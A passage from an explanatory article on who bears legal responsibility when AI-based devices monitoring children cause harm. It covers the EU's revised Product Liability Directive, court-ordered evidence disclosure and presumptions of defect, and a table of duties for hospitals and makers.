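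Parents who use a device at home have no ward log or hospital investigator to rely on, so after an injury they should keep the device and its packaging, save the alerts and the app's version number, and avoid updating or resetting anything. Returning the device to the maker for a refund could give away the main evidence.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect that arises after sale if the defect comes from an update or another part of the product that the maker still controls. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update. The harm covered by the directive includes medically recognised damage to mental health.

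The directive also helps families get evidence. Suppose the boy with the seizure band was in hospital in Dublin and the band came onto the market after that date. If his parents present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for the update. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

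The court must then presume that the band was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence that the court has ordered.
- The parents show that the band broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The parents show that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury.

The court must also presume a defect in a complex product, or the defect's causal role, if the parents show that it is likely but face excessive difficulty in proving it despite disclosure. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The parents still have to establish a good deal, and the maker is far better placed to find out what its update did. Both points weigh against the objection makers may raise, that the presumptions expose them to claims over errors no one could have avoided.

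The directive does not apply in England, although an English company that sells in the EU will have to comply with it there. It would also have helped little with most of the failings in Elise's case, because understaffing and false records are faults in care rather than in a product. The EU had planned a separate directive to make some fault-based claims involving AI easier to bring, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims against hospitals therefore depend mainly on each country's own law.

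### Duties to assign before switching the system on

A hospital can settle most of these questions in advance, in a document that staff and families can read. The Lords committee recommends that each NHS trust designate a senior person responsible for innovation. A system that monitors children would need other responsible people as well.

| Duty | Who should hold it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
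| Approve the start, and stop the system if the ward becomes unsafe | A named executive | Current staffing and fault figures, and power over the budget |
| Test updates on children's data and give notice of changes to alerts | A named person at the maker | Authority to delay a release |
| Answer alerts on each shift | A named member of staff, with cover for breaks | Time free from other checks |
| Chase missing fault reports as well as reading the ones that arrive | The chair of the project board | A list of the reports due each week |
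| Preserve logs and film after serious harm | The hospital and the maker, each with a deadline | A contract that suspends automatic deletion |
| Investigate | Someone outside the trust and the maker | Full access to records, logs and staff |
| Tell the family what happened | A senior clinician whom the family can contact | Freedom to share findings before lawyers have approved every word |

The contract should also settle how the hospital and the maker divide the cost of a claim, so that a family does not have to wait while the two argue. It should require the maker to answer a coroner's questions even when the coroner's report is addressed only to the hospital.

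Hospitals in England already have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell families openly when serious harm has occurred. The Thirlwall Inquiry found that the NHS had treated this duty as a way of defending itself rather than of involving families. Requiring a named clinician to meet the parents within days, and again when the investigation ends, would make it harder to use the duty defensively.

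Nobody should accept one of these duties without the means to carry it out. If a trust names a ward manager as responsible for safe use but does not let him appoint staff or switch off the camera, it has only decided whom to blame if a child is harmed. Before signing, he should write down what he needs, and any executive who refuses a request should sign the refusal.
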